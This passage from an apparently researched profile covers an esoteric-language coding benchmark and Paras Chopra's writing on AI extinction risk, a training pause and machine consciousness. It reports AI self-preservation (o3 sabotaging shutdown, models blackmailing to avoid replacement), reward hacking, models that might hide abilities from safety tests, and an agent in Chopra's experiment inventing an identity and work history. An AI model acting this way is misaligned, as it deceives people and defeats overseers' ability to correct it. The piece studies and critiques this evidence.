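| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, though nobody had told them to. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. In Python, an agent can name memory cells and reuse working arithmetic instead of keeping track of every position on Brainfuck's tape. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

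Sharma and colleagues then banned metaprogramming. GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved only 5 in the first study, so of the 74 problems it gained, roughly 24 came from working as an agent and 50 from metaprogramming. The split is approximate because the two studies differed in other ways, but the drop after the ban is good evidence that the generators caused much of the improvement. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it wrote them in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python.

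Describing the strategy to weaker models didn't help them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice based on Opus's approach. When it was also given a small library of helper code, taken mostly from Opus's work and containing no solutions, it solved 64, as many as Opus. With the same library, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. It seems that Sonnet couldn't build the tools itself, while Haiku couldn't make much use of them.

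The first paper's scores still show what models could do with a few attempts and no workspace. But the follow-up weakens the broader reading that they couldn't program in unfamiliar languages, since GPT-5.4 could already do so with ordinary tools. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems across the four languages, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure progress among the strongest agents. It still separates weaker agents, with Haiku averaging 24.7% and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The agents haven't been tested on Unlambda, which Sharma and colleagues left out because its interpreter was too slow.

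## Chopra's public writing and his views on AI risk and consciousness

Chopra first built an audience among startup founders, and much of his recent writing is about AI. He posts on X as @paraschopra and runs the blog Inverted Passion, which he began during a sabbatical just before handing Wingify to Sparsh Gupta in 2018. In July 2026 the blog displayed an invitation to "join 200k followers", but the figure is self-reported and it isn't clear which services it covers.

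Chopra told Prime Venture Partners that the blog's name comes from his advice to founders. He said they often fall in love with an idea and learn too late that nobody else wants it, as he had with his early projects. He advises them to invert that passion and get excited about finding out what other people are passionate about. Many of the older posts give similar business rules, such as defining a market as narrowly as possible. Gaur and Chopra also used the blog to offer grants of up to 50,000 rupees each to 24 people under 25 every year, in a post titled *Gaur & Chopra Escape Velocity Grant*. They had halted the programme by January 2023.

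His AI writing is spread more widely. In the blog post *LLM are universal simulators*, he argues that people undersell LLMs by calling them next-token predictors. He says that to predict weather forecasts, financial series and computer code well, a model has to infer how those domains work. He has a Substack newsletter for small experiments, including one in which he found that newer models are funnier. He reposts some of this work as "invertedpassion" on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. He also appears on podcasts, where he used to talk about bootstrapping and now also talks about AI research in India.

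### The argument for taking extinction seriously

Chopra set out his views on AI risk in *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, which he posted on the blog and LessWrong. He had just read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with current methods. The essay is undated, but Chopra probably wrote it in the last months of 2025. The book came out that September, and he describes OpenAI's goal of fully automating AI research, which the company announced in October, as recent.

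Chopra wanted to know whether there is a plausible route from further AI development to human extinction. He compares the question to nuclear war, where anyone can picture the steps from an escalating conflict to fallout and failed crops. He thinks that if someone can describe such a route for AI, people should take the risk as seriously as nuclear weapons.

Chopra starts his argument by defining an AI's goals as the states of the world that its mechanism tends to bring about. A thermostat, for example, tends to bring a room back to a set temperature, and he doesn't mind whether anyone calls that a want. This definition lets him discuss what an AI will do without claiming that it feels anything.

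Chopra used to think that a very intelligent being would choose sensible goals. He now accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips.

Chopra thinks the danger arises in training. Training an AI to reach a goal in many different situations reinforces whatever helps it succeed, including instrumental goals, which are useful for nearly every other goal. Chopra imagines an agent trained never to give up until it has solved a problem. The agent can't solve anything once it has been switched off, and it will do better with more resources and greater abilities, so he expects training to reinforce self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement.

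Developers can't avoid this just by choosing a kind goal, because they don't know how to instil one exactly. Humans evolved a drive for sex because it led to children, but then invented condoms to have sex without having children. Chopra expects AIs to end up with goals that are similarly close to the intended ones but different. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the essay, where he writes that an AI trained to win at chess will want only to win at chess. If training instilled the intended goal that reliably, much of the problem would go away, so his conclusion depends on the later account, in which training is imprecise.

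Chopra guesses how a powerful AI with odd goals would treat people by looking at how people have treated those weaker than themselves. He sees early democracy as a truce among men who could hurt one another, which is why it left out women and slaves. The vote spread, he suggests, once those who had it had little to lose by sharing it. Farmed animals can't retaliate, so people go on exploiting them. He traces empathy to the pursuit of status, a drive that an AI might not have. He sees no reason to expect kindness from a misaligned, genius-level AI running at 10,000 times human speed.

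Chopra concludes that extinction from superintelligence is plausible, "though, in no way guaranteed". His p(doom), the probability he gives to such a catastrophe, is "definitely non-zero", but he won't put a number on it. He puts the chance of reaching superintelligence on the current path close to one but gives no date.

A one-in-a-million risk would count as "non-zero", but Chopra evidently thinks the risk from AI is much larger, because he wants to change what the whole industry does. Even so, knowing that a risk is plausible isn't enough to decide how much to give up for safety. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war, for example, could both plausibly cause extinction, but their odds in any given century are very different.

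He also asks whether human extinction would be bad, which most writers on the subject take for granted. As a negative utilitarian, he gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. He answers that extinction would involve intense suffering and would probably destroy most of the biosphere. This addresses a violent extinction, but it is less clear what he would say about a painless one, which would also prevent all later human suffering. Critics of negative utilitarianism have long raised this objection.

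### A pause instead of a ban

Chopra writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a total and immediate ban on AI research, which he finds too extreme. He wants companies to slow the training of more powerful models while researchers speed up empirical work on intelligence, alignment, interpretability and consciousness. Later in the essay, he calls for "a temporary pause on training larger AI models". People could keep using existing models, which he thinks can already do a lot of good.

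Chopra disagrees with the book's prediction that an AI will seize power suddenly, leaving no time to react. He expects warning signs, because a series of increasingly agentic systems would come before superintelligence and researchers could watch how behaviour changes as the systems become more capable. He thought this evidence had started to appear. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism after being told to allow the shutdown. In another, by Anthropic, models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail.

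Both results are hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2025 argument by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that conflicting instructions might explain the shutdown result. A model told both to finish a task and to accept shutdown may simply be resolving the conflict badly. The blackmail study covered 16 models, but its scenarios made harmful action the only way to protect the model's goal, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). That review rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak.

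Chopra was right that some evidence would come before superintelligence, but about a year later it hadn't settled much. The two self-preservation studies in the review looked only at sudden crises, not at whether a model would hide its abilities or quietly gather resources over a long period. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, those behaviours matter most, and a model good at hiding its abilities would do well on safety tests.

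Chopra lists three uncertainties of his own:

- Researchers might never solve alignment. He asks whether it would be acceptable to stay at the current level for good and never get GPT-6.
- Nobody can study a true superintelligence without building one, so safety research on weaker systems may miss what matters.
- If only some companies stop, the others gain an advantage.

The pause he wanted didn't happen. OpenAI has already moved past GPT-6, announcing two newer models in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The third uncertainty complicates his middle position, because he writes that most proposals fall short without an enforced worldwide ban, and a temporary pause would need much the same enforcement. In practice, his proposal differs from the book's mainly in that it would end once there was enough data and would let research continue in the meantime.

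A pause would have little effect on Lossfunk, since it doesn't build foundation models. But it isn't clear that the lab's research is safe. In the essay, Chopra names continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones) and coherence over long tasks as problems that companies must solve to reach superintelligence. Lossfunk had both on its research list in March 2026. He acknowledges that safety research is "hopelessly entangled" with work on capabilities, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. He hasn't explained how he applies that standard to his lab's choice of topics.

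### How far the human analogy goes

Chopra says he is most uncertain about instrumental goals, because human evolution differs significantly from AI training. He also says that goals strong enough to threaten humanity may appear only in training runs far larger than anyone can manage soon.

One large difference is that AI developers choose what to reward, whereas natural selection had no aim. They can look at a model's behaviour and train against what they dislike. Animal breeding is a closer comparison, and people have bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. That doesn't guarantee success with something cleverer than the breeder, but it makes the prediction from human history much less certain. LLMs also learn from human writing, which is full of both selfishness and kindness. An AI might pick up something like empathy from it without having evolved any interest in status.

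Chopra's explanation of democracy weakens the comparison further. If people extend rights when they give up little by doing so, then a superintelligence with vast resources might lose little by leaving humans alone. It would still need a reason to do so, and he doubts that training would provide one.

The general argument from instrumental goals also has a gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that self-preservation would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first without substantial extra assumptions. An agent may not notice that survival would help, or it may care more about obeying the person with the off switch. To predict a catastrophe, the second claim also has to hold in the particular situations where an agent's actions could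 cause one.

Chopra's account of training fills part of this gap, since rewarded habits grow stronger whether or not anyone intended it. But training can reinforce only what an agent gets a chance to do. A chess program that can only move pieces never gets rewarded for buying more computers. He replies that an AI could adopt a goal from reading about it, as people take up exercise after reading articles on living longer. He cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on documents about reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring) makes it do more of it. This suggests that reading can change a model's behaviour, but it falls far short of showing that an AI could adopt survival as a goal and defend it against its developers.

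### What came of the promised experiments

Chopra said in the essay that Lossfunk would start a few projects on risky AI behaviour. The lab would look for instrumental goals in current agents, measure self-preservation, and study what happens when an AI has conflicting desires.

Judging by their titles, none of the 13 papers on the lab's March 2026 list is about these questions, and neither are the papers Lossfunk selected for its home page in June. The closest is a workshop paper on interpretable models of moral decisions. In March the lab's home page also listed the question of whether the orthogonality thesis is false, but the question was gone by June. If the thesis is false, that would undercut a premise of the essay. Other researchers have studied the subject. For instance, *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily LLM agents pursue instrumental behaviour.

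Chopra described a small experiment of his own in *Asking agents to make money to survive*. The piece is undated, but he used GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. He told AI agents to earn money by any means necessary. Each $100 would buy a million more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that ran out would "die". To keep the agents away from real people, he had GPT-5.6 Terra invent the replies from a simulated computer, internet, mailbox and bitcoin wallet.

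He compared two runs. In one, he told the agent that it had 10,000 tokens left. It expressed concern about its budget, grouped its actions to save tokens and kept reminding itself to stay within the law. Near the end it wrote, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems." In the other, the agent had a million tokens. It explored much more widely, and when a work platform asked for its real identity, it made up a name, birth date and address. It also claimed work experience it didn't have. Neither agent earned anything.

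With only one run of each kind, the contrast could be due to chance. The richer agent also got further into application forms, so it had more opportunities to lie. Chopra calls the study exploratory and says it needs more rigorous testing.

The experiment is also weak evidence about instrumental goals. He had ordered the agents to make money and told them they would die if they failed, so they didn't have to develop either goal while pursuing another task. A better test would be to give an agent an unrelated job and see whether it tried to get more tokens or avoid shutdown without being told to.

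Both agents correctly decided early on that they were in a simulation. In a further run, Chopra added a statement that the environment was real, but this only seemed to prime the agent to suspect a simulation. He suggests that safety training may push agents towards this belief because an unsafe task seems acceptable in a simulation. The threat of death may also have just looked like a test. Either way, the agents' suspicion is a problem for his plan to gather evidence before superintelligence arrives, because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently when the stakes are real.

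### Judging concepts by their consequences

*Position: Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences* turns Chopra's way of handling the word "want" in the essay into a general method. Chopra calls it his paper, and it is the lab's philosophy paper from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers questions such as whether LLMs can be conscious or what artificial general intelligence is.

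Chopra follows the American pragmatists, who judged ideas by the difference they make. He holds that a concept's value lies in the research it makes possible. He rejects two common approaches to intelligence and consciousness, the realist attempt to discover what they truly are and the quietist dismissal of such questions as word games.

Chopra calls his method "productive confusion". A researcher first works out what a word might mean, then, for each meaning, invents a question that an experiment could answer. In the dispute over whether LLMs have "world models", for example, the "world" could be the physical world, a board game or a field such as chemistry. A "model" could be a set of equations, a prediction of what happens next or a pattern inside the network. Each combination suggests a different test, and papers that seem to contradict one another may have tested different combinations.

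He treats intelligence the same way. Some researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals, and others as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Chopra would ask what each definition helps people build or predict, rather than which one is true. This approach works well when a vague word is holding up research, but it helps less when the disputed fact matters in itself, such as whether an AI is in pain.

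### AI consciousness and panpsychism

Chopra is the sole author of *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, a paper for a 2026 symposium on machine consciousness. Chopra (2026) argues that scientists should test theories of consciousness on people before applying them to machines. People can report what they feel, and researchers can compare those reports with behaviour, brain activity and the effects of anaesthesia. An LLM's statement that it feels curious isn't the same kind of evidence, because the dispute is over whether it reports a real feeling. He compares the problem to looking for water on a distant planet. Astronomers had to learn on Earth which pattern of light indicates water before they could look for it elsewhere.

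Researchers would pick one measurable aspect of consciousness, build a model that predicts when it occurs, and test the model on people. They would then apply the model to AI systems and look for surprising behaviour that it predicts. Chopra prioritises phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like from the inside, because it matters most morally.

He wants confidence in a theory to rise with each successful prediction, and to rise more when the prediction was surprising. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory starts with a 10% chance of being right and gives a certain result a 90% chance. If its rivals give that result an 80% chance, seeing it barely helps:

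(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

If the result has only a 5% chance under rival theories, the theory's probability rises to about 0.67. Chopra's example of a surprising result is a theory correctly predicting which kind of brain stimulation would make people see red where there is green.

By this standard, he considers current claims about AI consciousness premature. He describes two leading theories, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, as steps in the right direction, but says the evidence for them is still at an early stage.

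His method also has a limit, which follows from the same arithmetic. Two theories could agree about every experiment on people but disagree about whether the same process on a chip is conscious. Each human result would be equally likely under both theories, so no amount of human data would favour either. Chopra accepts a version of this limit. He says that if consciousness requires biology but makes no observable difference, no method can detect it and the question is idle.

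Chopra treats the moral question separately. He thinks ignoring real suffering is probably worse than showing needless concern, so he recommends leaning towards moral consideration when the evidence is ambiguous. In his view, a system deserves more caution the more validated signs of consciousness it has. But he also says no theory is yet validated well enough to support confident claims about AI, so it is unclear how much caution today's models deserve.

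In the AI-risk essay, Chopra writes that he holds "a panpsychist-like view that consciousness is pervasive in our universe" and that non-living things likely have experiences. It is hard to see what observation would support or contradict this view. By the test in his two papers, the claim is idle unless someone ties it to a theory that makes predictions.

The view can still serve as a hunch. In the consciousness paper, Chopra accepts that a well-tested theory might imply that a thermostat has experiences, and says scientists should then take the idea seriously. But his method doesn't support the word "likely", because no such theory has passed the tests he asks for.

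The two positions also imply different treatment of simple machines. According to the paper, a calculator shows no validated signs of consciousness and deserves no special moral concern. But if non-living things probably have experiences, a negative utilitarian has some reason to wonder about the calculator too. Chopra could answer that something can have experiences without being able to suffer, a distinction he draws in the paper.
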